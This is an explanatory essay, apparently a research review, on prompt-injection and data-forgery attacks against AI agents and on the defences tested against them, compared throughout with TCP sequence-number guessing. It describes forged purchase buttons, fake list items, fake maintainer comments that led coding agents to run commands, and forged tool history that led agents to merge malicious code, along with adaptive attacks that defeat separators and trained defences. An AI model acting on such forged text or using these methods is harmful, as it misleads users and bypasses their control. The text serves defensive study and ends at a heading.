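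The attack failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which randomised its labels at runtime. Choi and colleagues had worked out the format of Atlas's page summaries by examining the program, so they knew what an entry should look like, but not which label the purchase button would have.

Random labels are especially effective here because the attacker posts the review before the agent reads the page. If the software generates new labels for each reading, the right label does not exist yet when the attacker writes the review. The attacker can load the page in their own copy of the browser and see every label, but those labels don't help predict the ones another user will get. Bellovin's keyed formula gave TCP connections the same protection, because an attacker could not use one connection's sequence number to predict another's.

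### What happened when the attacker knew the nonce

Choi and colleagues also tested models outside any agent, because a failed attack on one product does not show why it failed. They prepared 157 cases, 112 with JSON and 45 with web pages. Most of the JSON came from real calendars, shared drives, mailboxes and software projects, with personal details removed. The web pages were artificial and followed Nanobrowser's format. In each case, the model had to find a particular value, such as the author of the first comment or the label of a submit button, or count or summarise the records.

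The defence was a six-character nonce, applied differently in the two formats. On web pages, random labels replaced the numbers. In JSON, the software appended the nonce to every field name, and the model was given an added instruction to trust only fields with the correct ending. The researchers then compared three attackers: one who used the original names or numbers without a nonce, one who guessed the wrong nonce, and one who had the right nonce.

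The table shows the success rates without the defence and with the defence when the attacker had the right nonce.

| Model | Web pages, no defence | Web pages, right nonce | JSON, no defence | JSON, right nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 41.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 40.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 73.3% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 1.5% |
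| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 60.0% | 31.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 100% | 43.3% | 3.0% |

No web attack succeeded on any model without the right nonce. In JSON, at most 3.0% of attacks succeeded with no nonce and at most 1.5% with a wrong one. The percentages are consistent with 67 JSON attacks and 15 web attacks per model, so a single web success would change a model's rate by almost 7 points. Zero successes in 15 attempts would also be compatible with a true rate as high as 18% for that model. The web result is more convincing because it held for all six models, whether the nonce was missing or wrong.

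On web pages, the defence clearly worked because the labels were secret. When the attacker had the right label and nothing else about the defence changed, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to between 60% and 100%. Random labels had not made the models better at spotting forged buttons. The models may even have chosen the fake button when its label was wrong, since a model cannot tell from a random label alone whether it belongs to a real element. In a working agent this would matter little, because the software would need an exact match for the label in its map and would find none.

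Against four of the six models, attackers who had the right random label succeeded more often than those facing ordinary numbers. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 33.3% to 73.3%. This may be because a number out of sequence looks suspicious, while random labels have no sequence to break. With 15 attacks per model, some of the increase could also be due to chance. Either way, a leaked random label is no safer than a number and may make the attack more persuasive.

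The JSON results need an explanation other than the nonce's secrecy. Even when the attacker knew the nonce, at most 3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 31% to 43% with no defence. If secrecy had been stopping the attacks, revealing the nonce should have brought the success rate back to near the undefended level. Across all six models, the percentages correspond to about 153 successful attacks out of 402 with no defence and 6 out of 402 when the attacker knew the nonce.

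Choi and colleagues take the low rate with a correct guess as confirmation that randomisation works for formats with named fields. The result shows that their defence as a whole worked, but not that randomness was the reason. The added instruction may have made the models examine the structure of each record more carefully. It can't have simply filtered out the forged fields, because those with the right nonce also met its condition. The unusual field names may also have made a forgery inside a message body stand out from the real fields around it.

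Testing the instruction with ordinary field names, and the nonce without the instruction, would help separate these explanations. If the instruction alone kept attack success near zero, developers could leave out the nonce, but the protection would then depend entirely on how a model responded to a sentence in its prompt. An attacker who studied the defence might find wording that defeated it, and a new version of the model might respond differently, whereas the map in a browser agent has neither problem.

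Without any attack, the JSON defence also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 81.2% to 74.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 83.9% to 78.6%. The other four models' accuracy changed by less than a point. Random labels on web pages made no difference to any model's accuracy.

Software can also enforce some checks on tool results. For example, *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a program outside the model that records values from trusted tools' identity fields and compares the targets of later tool calls with that record.

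### The nonce's length in TCP terms

The example nonce in the study mixes lower-case letters and digits. If the software draws each of the six characters at random from those 36, the number of possible values is

$$36^6 = 2{,}176{,}782{,}336,$$

which gives

$$b = 6 \log_2 36 \approx 31.0$$

effective bits when only one value is right. The label in the paper's example from ChatGPT Atlas has eight characters, all of them hexadecimal digits. If they are random, that makes 16^8 or 2^32 possible labels, the same as the number of TCP sequence numbers.

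| What the attacker has to guess | Effective bits |
|---|---|
| Button number on a page that is the same for everyone | about 0 |
| TCP sequence number, window of 65,535 | 16 |
| Six-character nonce | 31 |
| Eight-character hexadecimal label | 32 |
| TCP sequence number, exact match required | 32 |
| MCP session identifier of the length JFrog recommends | 128 |

On a web page, the nonce therefore has about twice as many bits as an attacker must guess to inject data into an ordinary TCP window, and guessing it takes about 33,000 times as many attempts. It is far shorter than a good session identifier, but an attacker also guesses far more slowly, because someone who plants a fake button has to wait for an agent to read the page. If the labels change with each reading, a failed guess doesn't rule out any labels for the next attempt.

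If agents read a popular page a million times a day, and each reading gives the attacker one guess, the average wait for one success anywhere would be about 2,177 days, or six years. If the six characters were hexadecimal digits, there would be only 2^24, or 16.8 million, possible values, and the average wait would be 17 days.

Longer labels would add protection but take up more space in the context. A 128-bit label drawn from a 36-character alphabet is 25 characters long, so a page with 200 elements would need 5,000 characters for labels alone. Eight or ten characters are probably enough for labels that last for a single reading. The earlier arithmetic for session identifiers is a better guide for a label that stays the same for months, or one that many attackers can test quickly.

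None of this helps if an outsider can predict the generator's output, as happened with NetWare and BIND. A browser agent should take its labels from the operating system's secure generator, as BIND now does for its identifiers.

The labels must also stay secret from the attacker, but a model may copy one into a public comment or a form. The leak is harmless if the software replaces the labels before the attacker reads that text. In the JSON version, the same nonce follows every field name, so one leaked value would let an attacker imitate all the fields. A leaked label on a web page exposes only one element, because each element has its own label.

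### Forged items in a total

Because finding a value in a record is easier to test than the work agents normally do, Choi and colleagues also attacked complete agents running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with email, shared files, chat, banking and travel bookings. They used 96 user tasks and wrote 108 attacks in which text in an untrusted field imitated a trusted record. With no added defence, 49.1% of the attacks succeeded. Random field names reduced this to 28.7% and slightly lowered the share of tasks the agents completed correctly when there was no attack, from 86.5% to 83.3%.

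The nonce cut the number of successful attacks from 53 to 31, so more than half of the attacks that had worked before still worked. These mostly added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For instance, when the user asked for the total of all transactions in an account, the agent included a fake transaction from inside an untrusted field, even though its field names were wrong. The nonce stopped attacks in which the agent had to read one particular field, such as a named person's account number.

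The difference comes from what the agent has to look at to answer the question. To say who sent an email, the model has to find the sender field, and the name with the right ending is the better match. To add up a column, it only has to recognise amounts, so it doesn't need to check the ending of each name, and no software checks it either. A nonce gives no protection if neither the model nor any software checks it. The query identifier gave no protection for the same reason in the Windows mail service, which accepted DNS replies without comparing them with the query.

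Ordinary code could do these sums more safely. In the tool's original JSON, the fake transaction is only text inside a description field, so a program that parses the data and adds up the amounts would never count it. The model would have to call such a program rather than do the sum from the text in its context. This works for totals and counts but would not help when the user wants a summary of what people wrote.

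The other defences in the test show that protection against planted instructions carries over poorly to forged data. Of 935 conventional attacks that planted instructions, only 0.2% succeeded against the agent without added defences. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that examines text before the model reads it, flagged 326 of those 935 attacks but none of the 108 forgeries. A second model, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 forgeries and asked for human review of the other 14, giving a correct explanation for only one of them. This check had little to detect because the agent was doing what the user had asked.

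Progent, which restricts tool calls with written rules, did slightly better than the nonce but needed a second model to write the rules. With Progent, attacks succeeded 22.2% of the time, and the agent completed 81.4% of its normal tasks. Only the strictest form of data-flow tracking stopped every attack, and it cut the share of completed tasks to 36.5%.

### Removing the punctuation

If a forged record depends on punctuation, software could delete the punctuation from untrusted fields before they reach the model. This defense doesn't rely on a secret that could leak. Choi and colleagues tested it on the same six models. In JSON, the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 3.0%, about as low as with the nonce. On web pages, it fell to 0% for three of the models but remained at 8.3% for GPT-5.2, 18.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

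Accuracy fell much more than with the nonce. Without any attack, the models had answered at least 81.2% of the JSON cases correctly, but once the punctuation was gone none got above 72.3%. On web pages, where every model had scored at least 97.8%, the best score fell to 80.6% and the worst to 67.2%. Honest text also contains punctuation, and a web address or file path loses its meaning when the separators disappear. These often occur in the fields that outsiders write. In 72 of the 112 JSON cases, the untrusted text was the body of a message, comment or issue report.

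Software that feeds a parser needs to change only the few characters the parser treats as boundaries, and the parser restores the original text afterwards. A model accepts so many substitutes for those characters that software feeding it has to remove a wide range of them permanently. The web results suggest that even this is not always enough, since a model may still recognise an entry from its words and layout.

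### Where there are no field names

A nonce has to be attached to something, such as a field name in JSON or a label in a web summary, but much of what an agent reads has neither. In a document with headings and paragraphs, the software could put random separators around a whole passage, but the passage would contain no name or label to protect. Choi and colleagues therefore limit their defence to key-value formats.

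In their attacks on coding agents, a developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a discussion on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Strangers can comment there too, so the agent has to rely on the name and role shown with each comment. The researchers posted a comment containing text made to look like a separate comment by a maintainer. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all treated that text as the maintainer's advice and ran the command it contained.

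GitHub's command-line program can return the comments as JSON or as plain text, and the attack worked with both. In the plain-text version, only bold type and line breaks separate an author's name from the comment. The software could always return JSON and add a nonce to the field names, but the result would depend on the kind of task, as it did in AgentDojo.

All three programs asked for approval before running the command. In Claude Code, the request described the command as the maintainer's suggestion, because the model that wrote the description had already treated the forged name as real. The approval step therefore added little protection there, since a user would have had to open the discussion in a browser to verify who had suggested the command.

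The researchers also forged the agent's own history. An outsider who submits a code change writes its description, which the agent reads before it fetches the code. In this attack, the description imitated the record of a finished inspection, including harmless code that the agent had supposedly just read. The same three agents merged the real, malicious change without looking at it. Only the boundaries between tool calls separated the agent's real history from the forged one. Claude Code marked these boundaries with fixed tags, and Codex used line breaks.

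The companies do not publish all of these boundary marks, but secrecy gives them only weak protection. Some formats are visible in open-source code or in what the agent displays. Choi and colleagues got the models to output the marks that only the companies' servers add, though they acknowledge that this will not always work.

The agent software records which tools it has called. This record sits outside the context, so an outsider's text cannot add an entry to it. The software could refuse to merge a change unless the record contains an inspection of the code, even if the context appears to include one. An author's name on a comment is harder to handle this way, because the model has to combine the name with the meaning of the comment.

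### Newer models and the vendors' response

The OpenAI and Anthropic models in these experiments date from August to December 2025, and both companies have released several generations since. In July 2026, Choi reported in *Agent Data Injection* that the click attack still worked on the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no success rates, so it is unclear whether the attack had become less likely to succeed. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI software, notes in its vulnerability database that no one had independently verified the success rates for the standalone models. Repeating the nonce experiments on current models would be particularly useful for JSON, where it is unclear why the defence worked.

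Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged Choi and colleagues' reports, while Nanobrowser had not replied by the time the paper appeared. Anthropic took Claude in Chrome out of beta in August 2026 with built-in defences against prompt injection, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). Such defences may not cover forged data. VentureBeat described prompt injection as hiding a malicious instruction in something an agent reads. It compared four leading companies' disclosures about prompt injection and found that no two matched. A low rate on a test of hidden instructions is weak evidence that an agent resists forged records, since the same agent's rates were 0.2% and 49.1%.

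Vendors can act against the click attack before models are able to recognise forgeries. The browser software assigns the labels, so it can use random values instead of a counter without retraining the model. A confirmation message that names the actual button, using the map rather than the model's description, would also give the user a chance to notice a purchase.

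## Random separators around untrusted text

A page of ordinary prose has no field names to add a nonce to, but software can place a separator, a distinctive string of characters, before and after the untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions in between. An outsider who knows the closing separator can type it in the middle of a web page, so that whatever follows seems to come from the developer or the user. If the software generates a new random separator each time the agent reads a page, the outsider can only guess it, as with random button labels.

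### From fixed marks to random ones

In 2023 a course made in partnership with OpenAI advised developers to put fixed punctuation marks around a user's text. In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, Willison (2023) showed that an attacker could defeat this by typing the same marks. He noted that developers could strip the marks from the input, or generate random ones that nobody could guess. He then demonstrated an attack that neither fix would stop, because the planted text contained no separators. It gave what looked like a finished answer to the user's request, then a new task, which OpenAI's model carried out.

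*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes three methods meant to make the boundary more obvious to the model. Delimiting marks the start and end of the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so that the marking runs throughout the text. Encoding converts the whole text into another form, such as base64, which the model must decode as it reads.

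Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 artificial documents, each with a planted request to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo when it was summarising documents. Delimiting cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text, so they recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

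They advised against delimiting, since anyone who learns the developer's instructions can copy the marks. They argued that developers should assume those instructions will leak, and could protect datamarking by choosing a new random mark before every call to the model. If the mark has *k* characters from a set of *N*, one guess succeeds with probability $1/N^k$. Five characters from the 32 ASCII punctuation marks would give 2^25 possibilities, or 25 effective bits. They also suggested inserting the marks at random points, because an attacker can avoid marks placed at spaces by writing without spaces. They gave no test results for the random versions.

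### Drawing from a pool of separators

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) tested random separators in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*. Their method, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), picks one separator pair at random from a pool of 84 for each request. To build the pool, they tried 100 candidates against strong attacks and kept the 20 best. They then used a language model to produce variants of these over several rounds, until they had 84 pairs that each failed against at most 10% of the attacks.

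They also calculated the chance that an attacker who knows the whole pool will succeed. Let *n* be the number of pairs and *q* the attack success rate when the attacker guesses the wrong one. If a correct guess always works, the chance is

$$P = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,q.$$

With 84 separator pairs and a *q* of 5% (the average limit for the pool), *P* is 6.1%. An unlimited supply of separators would lower *P* only to 5%. Guessing therefore contributes about one percentage point, and the rest comes from attacks that work without the right separator.

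Wang and colleagues tuned the pool to reduce *q*, and the features that helped had little to do with secrecy. Separators worked better if they had ten or more characters or included labels such as "BEGIN". Attacks succeeded at least 10% of the time against separators made of emoji. The wording of the developer's instruction mattered even more. With the same pool on GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best of five wordings and 95% with the worst.

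In the main test, Wang and colleagues combined the best separators with the best wording and made 6,000 attempts on each model, using a broader set of attacks. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. They were samples from earlier research and variants of them, so these rates are weak evidence of how PPA would perform against an attacker who studies it and adapts.

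### A new pair for each request

A fixed pool also lets an attacker keep using any separator that a model reveals in a reply, because the software will eventually draw it again. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, May 2026) replaces the pool with a new pair of separators for each request. For the opening separator, and again for the closing one, the software hashes the time in nanoseconds, a session identifier and a 128-bit random nonce with SHA-256. It keeps 24 hexadecimal digits of the output and surrounds them with equals signs and a label.

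Twenty-four hexadecimal digits give 96 effective bits. An attacker making a million guesses a second for a year would have about a 1 in 2.5 × 10^15 chance of success. Only the nonce provides this protection, because an outsider may be able to estimate the time and learn the session identifier. Anyone who can read all three values in a log can recompute the separators, so Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding a secret key in real deployments.

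They compared the new pairs with the old pool on 16 test texts. The table shows the attack success rates for the texts where the two methods differed most, and for one test repeated on a second model.

| Attack | Model | Trials per method | Pool of 84 | New pair each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling with an urgent tone | Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 88% | 38% |
| The same text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 | 45% | 38% |
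| Instruction split into pieces | Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 87% | 13% |
| Several techniques combined | Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 40% | 20% |

The results from 30 trials are less certain than the paper indicates. It uses the Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate behind an observed proportion *p* in *n* trials. The interval extends on either side of its centre by

$$\frac{z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

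where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an observed rate of one half, the paper gives this margin as 0.09 with 30 trials. The formula gives 0.168, and the margin falls to 0.096 only with 100 trials.

The result for the split instruction still holds after the correction, because its intervals are far apart, at 70% to 95% with the pool and 5% to 30% with new pairs. The intervals for the combined attack overlap, at 25% to 58% and 10% to 37%, and Dorzhiev and Liu call that result only directional. For the simplest attack in the set, the reported improvement from 10% to 6.7% is a difference of one trial out of 30.

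### Whether secrecy explains the improvement

The fall from 88% to 38% on Llama is too large to be chance, but neither guessed nor leaked separators can explain it. The attack text was the same in every trial. Even if it had contained one of the 84 separators, it would have matched the right one about once in 84 trials, which would explain roughly one of the 88 successes. No separator appeared in any of the model's replies in these trials, and a fixed text could not have included a leaked one anyway.

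The form of the separators is a more likely cause. The new ones are all long and labelled, which Wang and colleagues had found effective, while those in the pool vary in design and were tuned on GPT-3.5. A third test could separate the effect of form from that of secrecy by using one separator of the new form in every trial. If the success rate stayed near 38%, a fixed string would have worked as well against this attack. Dorzhiev and Liu did not report such a test.

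DeepSeek's result fits this explanation, since different models may respond differently to the same design. The fall from 45% to 38% may also be due to chance, because a gap that large would appear about a third of the time if the two methods worked equally well. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that the benefit depends on how vulnerable the model was to begin with, but two models are too few to establish that.

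*I Tested Delimiter-Based Prompt Injection Defense Across 13 LLMs*, a blog post by the pseudonymous developer Whetlan, gives more direct evidence on whether the separator's secrecy matters. Whetlan ran about 5,500 tests in which models summarised a document containing a planted instruction. With random separators of 128 hexadecimal digits, the models resisted 89.7% of the attacks, compared with 60.7% without separators. One type of attack included the real closing separator, as if the attacker had learned it. The models resisted 89.3% of those attacks, and 86.3% of those that crudely demanded that they ignore earlier instructions.

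Attackers who knew the separator did not do much better than the rest, which suggests that secrecy was not providing the protection. Knowing the random label did help attackers much more in Choi and colleagues' tests with web pages, because the model had to return the label and an attacker without it could not succeed. A separator is only a hint to the model about how to read a passage, and the model can follow or disregard it whether or not the attacker knows the string.

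Whetlan's tests all used one task, did not optimise the attacks, and did not include a fixed separator for comparison. Results also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. Two Claude models resisted every attack with or without separators, while Qwen Turbo resisted only 59% with them. As in the PPA tests, the wording of the instruction made a difference. A short order to ignore instructions inside the separators worked better than an explanation of the threat (96.3% against 89.1%).

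Random separators are still a sensible default. Generating a new pair added 2.7 microseconds per request in Dorzhiev and Liu's test, and a model that follows separators closely is more vulnerable to an attacker who can copy them. But the evidence so far supports clear marking and good instructions more strongly than it supports a high number of effective bits.

### Separators that the model repeats

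Dorzhiev and Liu also tested a text containing a request to repeat the strings around it. Llama repeated them in all 30 trials with the pool and all 30 with the new pairs, so anyone who can see the model's output can learn the separator. Another text contained imitation separators, and the model revealed the real one in 14 of 30 trials with the pool but in none with the new pairs. This second attack never achieved its main goal with either method.

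New pairs make such a leak much less serious, because the software will not reuse them. With the pool, one separator appeared as many as eight times in 100 requests.

An agent may read several pages while working on one request, so its software should generate a new pair of separators for each page. Otherwise, a separator leaked early in the task would still be valid later. Dorzhiev and Liu also recommend checking the model's replies for anything that looks like a separator before releasing them. In an agent, this check would also have to cover tool calls that send text to other people.

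### Persuasion from inside the boundary

A secret boundary stops an outsider from faking the end of a passage, but the passage can still influence the model. A model asked to summarise a page has to read all of it, including any text written to change the task. Willison's 2023 example worked this way, and the *q* in PPA's formula measures how often such attacks succeed.

Testing with a fixed set of attacks tends to underestimate this risk. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. A program proposed a text, tried it on the protected model, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

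One of the 12 was spotlighting with separators. On AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks that Choi and colleagues also used, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The human participants found 265 attacks that worked. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with the defence and without it. A common approach was to present the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, which does not require knowing or imitating the separator.

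Separators were the weakest form of spotlighting, and Hines and colleagues had already advised against them. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a defense closer to datamarking in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They inserted control tokens throughout the retrieved text and told Gemini 2.0 not to trust instructions between them. This was only marginally successful, even against attacks not adapted to it. A warning placed after the untrusted text worked much better.

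Two other defences in Nasr and colleagues' study relied on information hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign of planted instructions. The adaptive attack got past it in every case by redefining the task, without needing the key. MELON runs the task a second time with a hidden substitute request and checks for tool calls that occur both times. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

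These attackers made many attempts and saw the results. A blind attacker can do the same on their own copy of an agent, just as Morris's forger could open test connections. Shi and colleagues modelled such an attacker, who did not know the victim's conversation or private data. The attack program therefore tuned its text on invented conversations and then tried it on 500 others. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of three attack methods succeeded in more than 70% of the test cases in every setting. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

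Random separators do little to prevent this kind of practice. A persuasive text that works with many different separators does not depend on any particular one, so it is likely to work with the victim's as well.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers put identical passages inside five different role tags, which mark text as coming from the user, a tool or another source. They used these passages to train probes, simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigned to a text. Tags and writing style affected the same internal features, and style dominated when the two conflicted. A model may therefore process text written in the style of a user's request as if the user had written it. Making a separator harder to guess does not change the style of the text inside it.

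### Boundaries that outsiders can know but cannot type

Hines and colleagues compared prompt injection to a weakness in early telephone networks. The networks sent control tones over the same line as voices, so people who could imitate the tones made free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do the same in current language models.

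Reserved separators are a partial defense. Before a model reads a text, software converts it into numbered tokens. The software can reserve certain tokens for boundaries and never produce them from an outsider's text. An attacker who knows the boundary still can't type it, so it doesn't need to be secret or hard to guess. Attackers can still write imitations in ordinary characters, which the model must be trained to ignore.

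StruQ, one of the first defences of this kind, combines reserved separators with further training. According to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), it trains models to prioritise the instruction part of the input over the data part. StruQ's successor, SecAlign, uses pairs of good and bad responses to train models to prefer the good ones, and Meta SecAlign applies the method to larger models. The same paper links such training to shortcuts that can make models refuse harmless requests.

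Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train only a few new tokens. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, placed five such tokens before the whole input. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the researchers adjusted the new tokens' lists to make the model ignore planted instructions. The trained values were about a hundred times larger than those of ordinary tokens, so an attacker is unlikely to find ordinary words with the same effect. In a test of 31,000 examples, attacks succeeded an average of 0.24% of the time across four small models.

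Unlike DefensiveTokens, the four trained tokens in *LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) mark where the untrusted text begins. One sits at each end of the trusted instruction and one at each end of the untrusted data. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 0.5% of the time with the tokens in these positions, but 23.1% of the time when all four stood at the start of the input. Both cases used the same number of trained tokens, so the model had evidently learned to use the boundaries.

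With the full training method, no attack on that test succeeded against any of the four models. On three other tests, success rates ranged from 0.11% to 12.7%. Zhao and colleagues also tried five ways of imitating the boundaries, and the highest success rate was 0.48%, or one of the test's 208 examples. This is encouraging evidence that the defence resists forged boundaries, but the training data included the same five imitations. The researchers did not report results for attacks that a program had optimised against LTBD.

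Other trained defences did much worse against optimised attacks. The table compares Nasr and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with Chen and colleagues' results on AlpacaFarm, the 208-example test. The AlpacaFarm figures are averages over four models.

| Defence | Test | Fixed attacks | Optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting with separators | AgentDojo | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% |
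| StruQ, all model weights retrained | AlpacaFarm | 0% | 29% |
| DefensiveTokens | AlpacaFarm | 1.7% | 49% |

The rates from the two tests are not directly comparable because the attack methods differed. The AlpacaFarm attacks used the model's internal values, which are available for open models but not for most commercial ones. Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ by trial and error and succeeded in every case they tested. Most of those attacks imitated developer instructions, although StruQ trains models to disregard instructions in the data.

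The strongest recent reply is *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), written by some of the researchers who developed StruQ. *SecPO* identifies two faults in how Meta SecAlign was trained. The training kept the model close to the original, even on inputs where the original would obey planted instructions, and it used only weak, fixed attacks.

To correct the first fault, they defined an ideal model that responds to an attacked input exactly as the original model responds to the same input without the attack:

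$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{attacked}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here π gives the probability of each possible response. Nobody has such a model, but the researchers added the attacks themselves during training, so they also had the clean inputs. They could run the original model on those inputs and use its probabilities as the reference. To correct the second fault, they searched up to 240 candidates for a strong attack on each training example and trained the model to resist it.

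They then gave an attacker 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task. The attack success rate was 8.8% for their version of Qwen3.6-27B and 78.8% for Meta SecAlign. The highest rate across three adaptive attack methods was 13.3% for their model and 94.0% for Meta SecAlign. Their model performed about as well as before on nine tests of ordinary ability. Training can therefore make a model much less likely to be persuaded by injected text, which a harder-to-guess separator cannot do. A rate of 8.8% is still high if an attacker can target many agents and needs only one success.

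Attacks may also improve once a defence is public. Shi and colleagues saw this when Google trained Gemini 2.5 on strong attacks. The success rate of attacks tuned on Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% on the new model. When the researchers tuned new attacks on Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar task. Chen and colleagues tested their model with attacks that adapted to it, so their result is more reliable than the 18% figure, but it covers only the attack methods available in 2026.

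Trained boundaries also do not solve the problem of forged data, because StruQ, DefensiveTokens and LTBD teach a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, and a forged author name is not an instruction. A boundary around a whole email record would enclose both the genuine sender field and any fake sender field in the body. Software would have to put reserved tokens around each field that an outsider can write, and developers would have to train the model to accept names only from text outside those tokens.

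## Authentication codes and data-flow tracking

An unguessable number does not stop an attacker who can read it, so network engineers added cryptographic tags to the connections that most needed protection. The TCP Authentication Option puts a message authentication code (MAC) in every packet. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol used by secure websites, encrypts and authenticates the data that TCP carries.

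Researchers have tried to give agent contexts similar protection. A tag can show which program delivered a text, but text written by a stranger usually reaches an agent through a legitimate program. Other researchers have therefore built systems that track where each piece of data came from and limit what the agent can do with it.

### How a message authentication code works

To check a MAC, the receiver recomputes the tag with the shared secret key and discards the message if the result differs. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, described how to turn an ordinary hash into a function that computes such tags. The calculation runs the hash twice:

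$$\text{tag} = H\big((K \oplus \text{opad}) \,\|\, H((K \oplus \text{ipad}) \,\|\, \text{message})\big)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, *K* is the key, and ipad and opad are fixed, public strings. The symbol ⊕ means bitwise XOR, and ∥ joins two strings end to end. The inner hash covers the key and the message. The outer hash covers the key and the inner hash's output, and its result is the tag.

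The second pass, the outer hash, hides the state that the first pass ended in. Many hash functions work through a text block by block and output the state they reach at the end. With only one pass, someone who saw a tag could continue from that state and calculate a valid tag for a longer message.

Seeing past tags does little to help an attacker forge a new one. With HMAC, changing a single character of the message produces an apparently unrelated tag, which can't be calculated without the key. If the hash had a 128-bit output, the strongest attack known to Krawczyk and colleagues would need correct tags for about 2^64 messages under one key. Collecting them would take about 250,000 years on a link carrying a billion bits a second.

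An outsider who has recorded one message and its tag can also try possible keys on their own machine. The key must therefore be random, and Krawczyk and colleagues recommend making it at least as long as the hash's output. Guessing a tag is slower because only the receiver can check whether a guess is right. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend tags of at least 80 bits. An attacker making a million guesses a second would have about a 1 in 38 billion chance of guessing such a tag within a year.

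### Tags on TCP packets and TLS records

Routers that exchange Internet routes had long used an MD5-based option to keep forged packets out of their connections. By 2010 attacks on MD5 were improving, and the option offered no way to switch to another algorithm. *The TCP Authentication Option* (Touch, Mankin and Bonica, 2010) replaced the MD5 option. Its authentication tag, normally 96 bits long, covers the two addresses, the data and the TCP header, which contains the ports and sequence number. A forged reset that falls inside the acceptance window fails unless its tag is also correct.

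An eavesdropper could still record a genuine packet and resend it with its tag. TCP's 32-bit sequence numbers repeat after about 4.3 billion bytes, so on a long-lived connection an old packet could eventually fit the window again. Each machine therefore counts how many times the numbers have wrapped around and includes that count in the MAC calculation, so the same packet needs a different tag after each wrap.

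To stop replays from an earlier connection, the two machines derive fresh keys from their shared master key:

$$K_{\text{connection}} = \text{KDF}(K_{\text{master}},\ \text{addresses},\ \text{ports},\ \text{both ISNs})$$

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into many. Each new connection has new initial sequence numbers (ISNs), so tags from earlier connections are no longer valid. TCP's designers intended the ISN to keep out stale packets in 1981. It still serves that purpose here, but an attacker can no longer get around the protection by guessing the number.

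The option has drawbacks. A machine that restarts loses its connections' ISNs, so it can't produce a valid tag for a reset, and the other end ignores the reset. The challenge acknowledgements of the same year were designed to let such legitimate resets through. The option provides no way to agree on a master key, so administrators must install keys by hand or use a separate system. It also doesn't authenticate the error messages that routers send about a connection, such as the packet-size reports that Feng and colleagues later forged. Touch and colleagues recommended using IPsec, which can cover some of those messages, wherever practical.

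TLS works one level higher. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and forgery. The two machines agree on keys when they connect, so a browser can use TLS with a site it has never visited. They then divide the data into records. According to Packt's *Per-record nonce*, each side numbers the records with a 64-bit counter that starts at zero under every new key. The number goes into each record's cryptographic calculation, so a record sent twice or out of order fails verification.

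TLS cannot stop forged TCP resets, so Touch and colleagues suggest using both protections together where a connection needs them.

### Signatures that a model has to recognise

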